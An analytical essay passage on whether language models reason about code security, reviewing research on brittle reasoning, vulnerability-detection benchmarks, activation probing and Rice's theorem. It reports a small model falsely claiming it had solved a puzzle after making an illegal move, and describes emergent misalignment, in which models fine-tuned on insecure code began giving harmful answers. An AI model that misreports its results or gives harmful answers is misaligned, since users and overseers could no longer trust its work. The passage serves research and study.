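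In their main thought experiment, a very clever octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two people on separate islands exchange messages in English. It learns to predict their replies and notices which words occur in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only reuse old replies to similar messages, such as ones about mangos and nails. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Treating words as interchangeable because they share contexts is close to what Chang and colleagues define as pattern matching.

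Bender and Koller also apply the argument to Java. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function that turns its inputs into outputs. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They call this test "ridiculous" because nothing in the data shows what happens when the code runs.

However, Bender and Koller acknowledge that GitHub contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them. They add that developers would first have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests, but they do not explain why a network could not learn this itself. Predicting a test's expected value lowers the training loss, as with any other token, and a model can predict that value more easily if it computes what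 the function returns.

The gap between form and meaning is also smaller for code than for coconuts, because a program's inputs and outputs are often text. For the balance lookup, a single forum post could contain the name O'Reilly, the broken query and the resulting error message.

Reinforcement learning narrows the gap further because it rewards the model based on what happens when its code runs. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, and accept that other kinds of data can supply some meaning. Their argument therefore does not apply, as it stands, to coding models trained with reinforcement learning.

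Pattern matching might still fall short of secure reasoning for two reasons. A model may learn from functional tests how code handles an ordinary input, such as the name Smith, but learn little about how it handles an attacker's input. The code also may not record what its owner intended.

### Does the training objective determine what a model learns?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues call such a system a stochastic (governed by probability) parrot. They argue that its text cannot rest on a model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

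The training objective alone doesn't establish that a model only matches patterns, because it specifies which predictions get a low loss but not how the network must arrive at them. If the training text contains many lines such as "17 × 23 = 391", a network can memorise the common ones, but to predict the digits of products it has never seen, it needs some procedure equivalent to multiplication. Only experiments can show which method a network has learned, so researchers look inside models for signs that they track what a program does.

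A shortcut may predict the training text almost as well as a general procedure, so a low loss does not guarantee that the network learned the procedure. Bender and Koller cite a test in which BERT, an early language model, did well at judging arguments until researchers added versions of the arguments with one part negated. Its score then fell to chance, which suggests that it had been relying on words that tended to accompany the right answer.

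Veracode, which sells a code scanner, states the conclusion about security most directly. In TechRadar's *AI models can’t fully understand security* (2026), the company's chief technology officer wrote that models "can't reason about threat models", and the headline adds that they never will. The essay gives two main reasons: training code isn't labeled as secure or insecure, so models treat both as valid answers, and even the largest models cannot hold enough context to determine which data is dangerous.

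Neither reason shows that pattern matching can never amount to secure reasoning. The effect of security reminders suggests that models can learn the difference between secure and insecure code from context, without labels. Limited context is a constraint on particular models that developers can relax.

*Why LLMs are plateauing*, a companion essay in TechRadar by Veracode's technology chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, makes a milder argument. It acknowledges that OpenAI's reasoning models did much better, perhaps because of their training, and urges AI labs to give security more priority. If better training can raise scores this much, the low average is due at least as much to how developers have trained models so far as to any permanent limit.

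### Early evidence of brittle reasoning

The main evidence that models rely on shortcuts comes from studies of arithmetic and puzzles, where researchers can generate new problems and check every answer. These studies tested models that are no longer current.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied problems that require many small steps, including multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but did far worse on larger ones, even when the training included worked steps. Extending the training to 60 passes through the data did not help.

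The worked steps were also unreliable. Of the correct answers to problems with a 4-digit and a 2-digit number, 82.3 percent had at least one mistake in the working, so the model cannot have reached those answers just by following the steps it wrote. Its correct answers also tended to involve partial calculations that were more common in the training data. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of known calculations instead of applying a general method. The correlation fits that explanation but does not prove it, since common fragments may also be easier.

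Small errors can compound over a long chain of reasoning. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and errors are independent, a chain of n steps is correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 percent, a 100-step chain is entirely correct only about 37 percent of the time. Tracing tainted data through a program is a similar task, because each step may be easy but a single mistake can make the conclusion wrong.

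Dziri and colleagues' argument depends on models rarely recovering from mistakes. If a model makes an error with probability ε at each step and recovers from one with probability c, the formula in their proof gives a long-run accuracy of c / (c + ε). They expect c to be tiny because recovery would be a matter of luck, but a model that checks its work could have a much higher c. With an error rate of 1 percent and a recovery rate of 9 percent, accuracy would settle at 90 percent however long the task. They also note that their result applies to any system that carries out the steps with occasional errors, which would include a person doing long multiplication.

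McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested a prediction about next-token training. If a model's abilities grow out of predicting text, it should do better when the task or the answer is common in text, even if probability is irrelevant to the task. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. These are some of GPT-4's results:

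| Task | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher (likely or unlikely sentence) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely result) | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |

In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with the shift of 13 that is popular online. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English that begins much like the right one.

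This is a serious weakness for security, where the safe answer may be the unusual one. It fits Vero and colleagues' finding that o1's working programs were more often vulnerable in less popular frameworks. But McCoy and colleagues' results do not show that GPT-4 lacked a general method. A model that only guessed likely sentences would almost never decode an unlikely one, yet GPT-4 did so 13 percent of the time. It seems to have had a general method but applied it unreliably, with a bias towards familiar text. McCoy and colleagues also analysed only the effect of next-word prediction, leaving later training for future work.

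*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result in school mathematics. It turned 100 questions from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions, perhaps because the original questions had leaked into their training data, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

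The researchers also found it "striking and concerning" that scores varied between versions even when only the names changed. When both names and numbers changed, one model's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points and another's by about 15. Chance could explain much of this variation. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18. The expected gap is smaller if the model always gets some questions right.

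In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail to school math problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered scores by up to 65 percent, and even o1-preview, then a leading reasoning model, did significantly worse. The models may have learned to assume that every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. That assumption is useful in exams, but a security reviewer has to work out which details of a program matter.

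Later models did much better on at least some reasoning tests. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compared leading models from December 2023, August 2024 and June 2025 on logic problems. Examples and instructions to reason step by step helped the oldest models a lot. The later ones wrote out their reasoning without being told to, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect. The researchers still call this imitation in their title, so they don't think a high score shows that a model reasons.

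### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time, with 25 attempts at each size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8.

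Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with 5 disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8. Around that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm made no difference.

In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may depend on solutions they have seen.

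Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the list of moves can exceed a model's maximum output, and models sometimes stop early, remarking that the pattern continues. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

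The impossible puzzles were a clear mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them. The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to write out the solution for about 12 disks, but acknowledges that most models failed before 9. With 8 disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 required moves. The program doesn't settle the question either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and a model could write the solution from memory.

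Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a fixed number of moves at a time. The model still began to fail at Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it handled 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

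Small models can also misreport their results. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B attempted the Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks, which takes 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, then reported at step 63 that all the disks had reached the target peg. In a security review, the same kind of error would be reporting that vulnerable code is safe.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for the collapse. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up until the model picks a wrong one. In a simple case, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c is

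1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 11 percent at length 300. A graph of this would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, although the model uses the same method throughout.

The formula fitted most of the results well, but it was consistently off in some cases and failed completely in one. A good fit does not prove that the proposed cause is right, and Raju and Netrapalli found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. Still, their results show that a steep fall in accuracy does not prove that a model lacks a general method. Raju and Netrapalli also point out that models can easily write programs to solve such puzzles. Similarly, a coding agent could hand a long data-flow trace to a static analysis tool.

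### What counts as going beyond the examples?

Skeptics sometimes say models merely interpolate between training examples. In geometry, a new point is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the known points, meaning it is a weighted average of them. For points on a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

By this definition, models hardly ever interpolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that a new example almost surely falls outside the hull once data has more than about 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes this to the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies close to its surface. A square whose sides shrink by 10 percent keeps 81 percent of its area, but a 100-dimensional cube shrunk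 the same way keeps only 0.003 percent of its volume.

This does not show that models reason. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the usual definition is a poor indicator of how well a model will generalise. A skeptic could reply that distance from the training data matters instead. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull, but only to a limited extent. However, *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain mathematical functions with very many inputs, learning can extend reliably beyond the data if the new cases are not too far out.

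Results about smooth functions may not carry over to programs, where a tiny change in the text can greatly change what the program does. The two versions of the balance lookup look alike, but only one is open to SQL injection. Two secure programs may also have hardly a line in common. A useful definition of interpolation for code therefore has to consider what programs do as well as how similar they look.

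Chang and colleagues' notion of coverage is a better starting point because it depends on what fragments of input do, not how similar they look. To test whether a model goes beyond pattern matching in this sense, researchers would need programs outside the coverage of its training data. This is difficult for commercial models because outsiders rarely know what the training data contains.

### Impossible, or only unreliable?

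The skeptics' argument can lead to a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong claim is that no system trained to predict text can reason about security, however good its data and training. The weak claim is that such systems are unreliable where rare cases matter. The experiments above support the weak claim for the models of their time. They cannot establish the strong claim, because the failure of some models does not show that every possible model will fail.

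If using patterns ruled out reasoning, human experts could not reason about security either, since they also rely on patterns. An experienced reviewer may notice at a glance that a SQL query was built by joining strings. But experts can also slow down and trace the code when no familiar pattern applies, and the comparison does not show that models can do the same.

One model could refute the strong claim if it reliably judged programs whose security it could not have learned from examples. To test this, researchers could invent a programming language with its own security rules and write pairs of programs that differ in one detail, so that only one of each pair is secure. They could establish the right answers by proof or by checking every case. If the model succeeded consistently, including on programs much longer than any examples in the prompt, its success would be very hard to explain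 as copying or interpolation.

Some skeptics would still object that the model had only imitated reasoning. They would then be applying the process standard, which makes evidence about what happens inside the model relevant. If no evidence of either kind could change their minds, their claim would be a decision about how to use the word "reasoning" rather than a prediction about what models can do.

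The weak claim is harder to refute, because a model can succeed impressively in a few cases and still fail often. To refute it, researchers would have to show that the model's error rate on rare cases is low enough for the purpose, or at least no higher than a competent human reviewer's. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, they would need to test about 300 randomly chosen rare cases and find no errors. Even that test would not measure how the model performs against an attacker who can search many inputs for ones it gets wrong.

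## Do models track what a program does?

A reviewer who understands a program can tell which edits change what it does. In version A of the balance lookup, renaming the variables or adding blank lines leaves the flaw in place, while replacing the joined string with a question mark removes it. Researchers use both kinds of edit to test whether a model judges a program by what it does or by how it looks.

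### Two kinds of edit

In the first test, the edit changes the program's appearance but preserves its meaning, so the model's verdict should stay the same. In the second, a small edit fixes the flaw, so the verdict should change from vulnerable to safe. Both tests are necessary because a model that calls every program vulnerable would pass the first test every time but never the second.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran both tests on six leading detectors of the time, which were language models fine-tuned to label a C function as vulnerable or safe. Their accuracy on ordinary test data averaged 65.7 percent. Eleven meaning-preserving edits lowered this by only 2.5 points on average, but the effect varied widely. Extra whitespace and new variable names hardly mattered. Adding an unused function lowered one detector's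 accuracy by 18 points, and pasting other code in as a comment lowered another's by more than 11, although comments have no effect when a program runs.

The researchers then trained the detectors on edited code. The detectors recovered about 69 percent of the lost accuracy when the training and test data had the same kind of edit, but when the edits differed, the loss was about 30 percent larger than without edited training data. Learning to ignore one kind of edit did not help the detectors ignore others.

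For the second test, Risse and Böhme paired about 13,100 vulnerable functions from two open-source projects with their patched versions. The six detectors' average accuracy fell to 43.4 percent. A detector that ignored the patch would give both functions in a pair the same verdict and score exactly 50 percent, so the lower score means that, on average, the detectors flagged patched functions more often than vulnerable ones. CodeBERT flagged 59 percent of the vulnerable functions and about 85 percent of the patched ones.

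The researchers took the vulnerable functions from an existing collection but extracted the patched ones from the projects, so formatting differences may have affected the verdicts. If so, the detectors still relied on something irrelevant, but the 43 percent figure is weak evidence of how well they can notice a real fix.

### Early results for chat models

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, a set of 228 pieces of code for testing chat models. They wrote 48 of them by hand, covering eight types of flaw, with a fixed version of every flawed program. GPT-4 did best of the eight models, judging 43 of the 48 correctly with its best prompts.

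Other programs in the set contained misleading edits. In one group, the researchers renamed an unsafe function "non_vulnerable". With the simplest prompt, CodeLlama 34B then misjudged 9 of the 12 programs it had judged correctly before. GPT-4 made no such errors with that prompt, but it made three with a prompt that told it to reason in steps. Changing names or adding library functions led GPT-4 to a wrong answer in 17 percent of cases, and Google's PaLM 2 in 26 percent.

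CodeLlama seemed much more robust when the edits were trivial. With the simplest prompt, it lost no correct answers across 84 edited programs. But in another part of the study, with the same prompt, it flagged both the flawed and the fixed versions of two programs every time. Its verdicts may therefore have been stable because it tends to flag everything.

One of the fixed programs resembles version B of the balance lookup. One function prepares a query with placeholders and a separate list of values, and another passes both to the database. This is safe, but none of the models followed the values from one function to the other. GPT-4 reported that the program put the username and password into the query without cleaning them.

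A few months later, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a larger and cleaner collection of real C and C++ functions. The paper reports results as F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector finds most of the flaws and most of its alarms are right. A version of StarCoder2 trained on BigVul, an older collection, scored 68 on BigVul's test functions and 3 on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 18.

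The model's score on BigVul was inflated. Nearly 13 percent of the vulnerable functions in the test set were copies of functions in the training set, and an earlier check had found that only a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct. But PrimeVul is also harder because only about 3 percent of its functions are vulnerable, so even a low rate of false alarms produces enough of them to outnumber the real flaws and lower F1.

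Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, showing it one function at a time. When it reasoned step by step, it judged both functions correctly in 12.9 percent of pairs, compared with 22.7 percent for random guessing. It scored lower mainly because it flagged both functions as vulnerable in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 did have some slight ability to recognise a fix, although Ding and colleagues concluded that it was no better than chance. It got 8.3 percent of pairs backwards, clearing the vulnerable function and flagging the patched one, whereas a random guesser gets pairs backwards about as often as it gets them right.

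### Do newer models notice the fix?

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* repeated the test in 2026 with much newer models, though still stronger ones have come out since. The table shows results for five of them on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The last column, calculated from the others, covers only pairs where a model gave the two functions different verdicts:

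| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Backwards | Right when verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 85% |

When Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two functions different verdicts, it correctly identified the flawed one nine times out of ten (last column), though it rarely changed its verdict when the flaw was gone. The figure for GPT-4 in the earlier study was 61 percent, on a different but overlapping set of pairs. A model that ignored the difference between the two functions would average 50 percent. The first column, by contrast, suggests almost no progress since GPT-4 and places a small open model above Opus.

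Newer models therefore respond to fixes, mostly in the right direction. Some of this could be memorization, because many of the pairs were public before training. The models also gave both versions the same verdict in at least two-thirds of pairs, so the code the two versions share usually determined the verdict.

F1 scores don't reflect any of this. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models on this set, at 67, because it flagged nearly every function. A program that flagged every function without reading it would also score 67 on a set where half the functions are vulnerable.

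Other recent studies support the same conclusion. *TREAT* (2025) found that top models did markedly worse on pairs than on single functions. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), leading models raised false alarms on 15 to 46 percent of safe functions, and two of them labelled about 69 percent of all samples vulnerable. *PatchCon* (November 2026) still described telling vulnerable code from its patched version as a challenge.

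Training on labelled examples can make this worse. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned without explicit reasoning flagged patched functions, apparently because these still looked like the vulnerable ones. Models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning were more robust but nearly always had lower F1 scores. We would expect this if F1 rewards shortcuts and these models use them less.

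### Can anyone judge a function without its callers?

Like Veracode's one-function tasks, these tests may require something no reviewer could do. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a function in TensorFlow Lite, software for running neural networks on small devices. The function splits data into equal parts by dividing by the number of parts, so it crashes if that number is zero. This is a vulnerability if an attacker can make a caller pass in zero, but harmless if every caller checks the number first, and a reviewer can't tell which is true from the function alone.

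To find out how common such cases are, the researchers examined 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 had actually caused a vulnerability, and in every case a reviewer would have needed information from outside the function to recognize it. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, invented a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

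Detectors had nevertheless scored well on some of these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function, not the order of the words. It reached an F1 of 86 on BigVul, where the best published detector reached 96. High scores on BigVul are therefore poor evidence that a model understands code. Word counts were far less effective on DiverseVul, a newer dataset, where the classifier scored 11 and the best detector scored 48.

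The objection also weakens some of the evidence against models. A cautious reviewer who flagged any function that some caller could misuse would flag many patched functions too, since a patch fixes one problem and leaves the function's other assumptions in place. This might partly explain why GPT-5.2 tends to flag both functions. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs, so we don't know what a good score would be.

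It would be fairer to ask which of the two versions is more likely to be vulnerable, because the callers are normally the same for both. The 2026 study did something similar with six open models. For each version, the models were asked whether it had a vulnerability, and the study compared the probabilities they gave to "yes". The vulnerable version got the higher probability in 45 to 55 percent of pairs, about the same as chance. These models had at most 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for larger reasoning models.

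Systems that give a model more information than the function alone have done better on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs. *AEGIS* (2026), which guides a model with a graph of the code, got more than 100 pairs right. According to the 2026 study, another system got 64 percent right by first having models write a contract, a description of how the code should behave. That is several times the best score of any single model shown only the function. The gain suggests that part of the difficulty was knowing what the code was supposed to guarantee.

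### Predicting a program's output

Judging whether code is secure takes several skills, including following the code, imagining an attack and guessing what the owner wants. Other tests isolate the first skill by giving a model a short function and an input, and asking for the output. For example, a function that removes the vowels from a string and reverses the rest would turn "O'Reilly" into "yllR'".

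CRUXEval, introduced in 2024, contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Its creators kept only functions that an undergraduate programmer could work out mentally, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For each function, the model predicts the output for a given input and, as a separate task, finds an input that produces a given output.

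Scores for predicting a program's output have risen a lot. On a sample of 200 functions, *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports 17.5 percent for Llama 2, 36.5 for CodeLlama and 45.5 for DeepSeek-Coder, all older models with about 7 billion parameters. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0 percent for Code World Model, which Meta trained partly on traces, step-by-step records of programs as they ran. Text strings made up 46 percent of the correct outputs but 73 percent of the model's wrong predictions. The model may get strings wrong more often partly because a token often covers several characters, which makes it harder to work on single letters.

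In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 tasks when it worked as an agent. But an agent can run the function, so a perfect score does not measure how well the model can follow code by itself.

A model can learn a good deal about what programs do from traces, which are text records of programs running. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding Python traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter version of Code World Model raised its score for predicting outputs from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. The skill did not carry over to larger tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported problems in real projects, the model scored 18.6 percent without the traces and 18.4 percent with them.

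A model can also produce a correct output through a lucky guess or a shortcut. REval, a related benchmark, therefore tests the steps of execution as well, such as which line runs next and what value a variable holds. It lowers a model's score for answering a later question correctly after missing an earlier one. This is closer to the process standard, which requires a model to reach its answer by following the program.

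Predicting the output for one input is still far from secure reasoning, which has to cover every input an attacker might choose. CRUXEval's other task, finding an input that produces a given output, is more like an attacker's problem, but the output is specified and a suitable input always exists. A security reviewer has to work out what would count as harm, and there may be no input that causes it.

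### Reading a model's activations

A model's behaviour alone cannot establish how it reaches its answers, so some researchers study its activations, the numbers that its layers produce for each token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the program from the activations alone, such as whether the customer's name in the balance lookup is tainted when it reaches the query. If the probe is accurate on programs that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about taint.

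A probe may succeed without the model having worked out the property. The activations also record which tokens the program contains, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn during its own training to trace the data from those. Even if the model has worked out the property, it may not use the information. Researchers can check this by altering the activations and seeing whether the model's output changes.

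Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed an experiment to address the first problem. They trained a transformer from scratch to predict the next token in small programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text introduced each program with several examples of the grid before and after it ran, but never showed the grid partway through. As training progressed, a probe became increasingly accurate at reading these intermediate grids from the model's activations.

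To test whether the probe was interpreting the programs itself, Jin and Rinard gave the robot's instructions new meanings. If "turn left" meant "move forward", for example, the text of a program would stay the same but its intermediate grids would change. They trained a new probe to read these new grids from the same activations. If the activations held only the program's text and the probe did all the interpreting, the new meanings should have been about as easy to learn as the old ones. The new probe did clearly worse, so the model itself must have done some of the interpreting, using the meanings the instructions had in its training data.

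This experiment is direct evidence against the first step of the skeptics' argument, that training on text teaches a model only the regularities of text. It does not refute Bender and Koller's argument about learning from code alone, because the training text included inputs and outputs. Real training data contains such examples too, though much less regularly. Programs that move a robot on a grid are also far simpler than a web application with thousands of functions and an attacker. The experiment shows what next-token training can produce, but not how far commercial models do the same for real programs.

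### Internal features for flawed code

The 2026 study of function pairs also trained probes, this time to pick out the vulnerable version in each pair. To keep the probes from relying on length, it used 564 pairs whose versions were almost equally long. Across 67 models, the typical probe was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a method based on word counts. In the six models for which the study directly compared probes with the models' own written verdicts, the verdicts ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 50 to 57 percent of all pairs.

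The probe's results are better explained by added code than by models knowing which version is vulnerable and failing to say so. Most patches add code, often a check, and the probe learned from labelled pairs that such additions indicate a patched function. The activations may encode only that a check is present, with the link between the check and security coming from the probe's training. In 125 pairs where the patch removed code instead, the typical probe was right just 55 percent of the time. The researchers did not test whether altering the activations in the probe's direction would change a model's verdict.

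*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did alter a model's activations, but it studied ordinary programming errors rather than security flaws. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2, some of these features predicted incorrect code well, with an F1 of 82, but the features meant to predict correct code reached only 50. The gap makes sense if a single token can reveal an error, while correctness depends on the whole program.

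The researchers also found features they could adjust to steer the model towards correct code. These features kept working in the version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, even though the autoencoder was trained only on the base model. So at least some of what a model learns about errors in pretraining survives later training and can affect what it writes.

The clearest intervention for security is by Wendlinger and colleagues, who made Llama 3.1 8B switch between safe and unsafe database queries. They also measured how strongly each token of a finished program aligned with the direction they had used to cause the switch. The most strongly aligned tokens pointed towards security in a function that stored passwords safely, and away from it in a version that used MD5, an outdated method that attackers can defeat.

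However, both examples involve flaws that are visible on the surface. A model can recognise MD5 by its name and a parameterised query by its question mark, so the password example does not rule out that the direction represents only what secure code looks like.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) and *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) also change activations to make generated code safer, and the second focuses on cryptography. If there were a single internal feature for insecurity, a direction found using one type of flaw should also work on others. According to the second paper, it remains unclear whether steering transfers between types of vulnerability.

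A better test would use code that looks the same whether or not it is secure. In version A of the balance lookup, the line that builds the query is identical whether or not the name is tainted. If the activations at that line pointed in different directions depending on where the name came from, and swapping them changed the model's verdict, that would be good evidence that the model tracks data flow and uses it to judge security.

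### Insecurity or intent?

Fine-tuning on insecure code provides a different kind of evidence. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with vulnerable programs. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

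Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational, for example in response to a user who wanted vulnerable programs for a security class.

The first comparison suggests that the models could distinguish secure from insecure code in some way. Otherwise, both kinds of training should have had similar effects. The programs did not need to be labeled as insecure, so the models must have detected the difference from the code, using what they had learned earlier.

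The educational examples in the second comparison also contained insecure code, but the reason for writing it was different. This suggests that the reason, rather than the insecurity, changed the models' wider behaviour. An assistant is being helpful if it gives a teacher the flawed program they asked for, but careless or malicious if it gives the same program to someone who wanted working software. The most natural reading is that fine-tuning made the models more like an assistant that would write such answers, and that this character carried over to other topics.

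The results therefore suggest that models represent intent, and that this depends on some ability to recognise insecure code. Crude pattern matching would not predict this, because the same kind of code had different effects depending on the purpose of the request. The results are much weaker evidence of secure reasoning, because many common flaws are easy to recognise, and a model that had only learned to associate joined SQL strings with warnings about hackers could behave in the same way.

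Researchers could test whether models track what a program does by fine-tuning one model on programs that contain no suspicious-looking line and are vulnerable only because of how distant parts interact. They would fine-tune a second model on nearly identical programs in which one of those parts makes the program safe. If only the first model's behaviour changed, the models must be able to distinguish the vulnerable programs from the safe ones.

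## Do theorems about computation settle the matter?

Experiments alone cannot show that models will never reason about security, but a theorem could. Both sides of the dispute cite theorems about what computers can and cannot decide, including some about transformers.

### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. This is the halting problem. To see why it has no general solution, suppose that someone has written a function called "halts" that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write this:

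```
def g():
    if halts(g):
        loop_forever()
```

If "halts" reports that g stops, g loops forever, and if it reports that g runs forever, g stops. Either answer is wrong, so no such function can exist.

In the 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property that depends only on behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Being open to SQL injection is one such property, and *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) lists memory safety as another. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an "if" statement, which a simple search can settle.

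The proof shows that a perfect security checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is open to SQL injection. Take any program P and any input i, and write a new program around them:

```
def t(name):
    simulate(P, i)           # P cannot touch the database
    return lookup_a(name)    # version A: joined string
```

If P stops on input i, the new program then runs version A of the balance lookup, which an attacker can exploit. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches the database, so the flaw does no harm. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops, and no procedure can determine that for every P.

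The theorem only rules out a procedure that is right about every program. Many programs are easy to judge, including both versions of the lookup. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all. But this is impractical, because even a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

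### The same limit applies to people and tools

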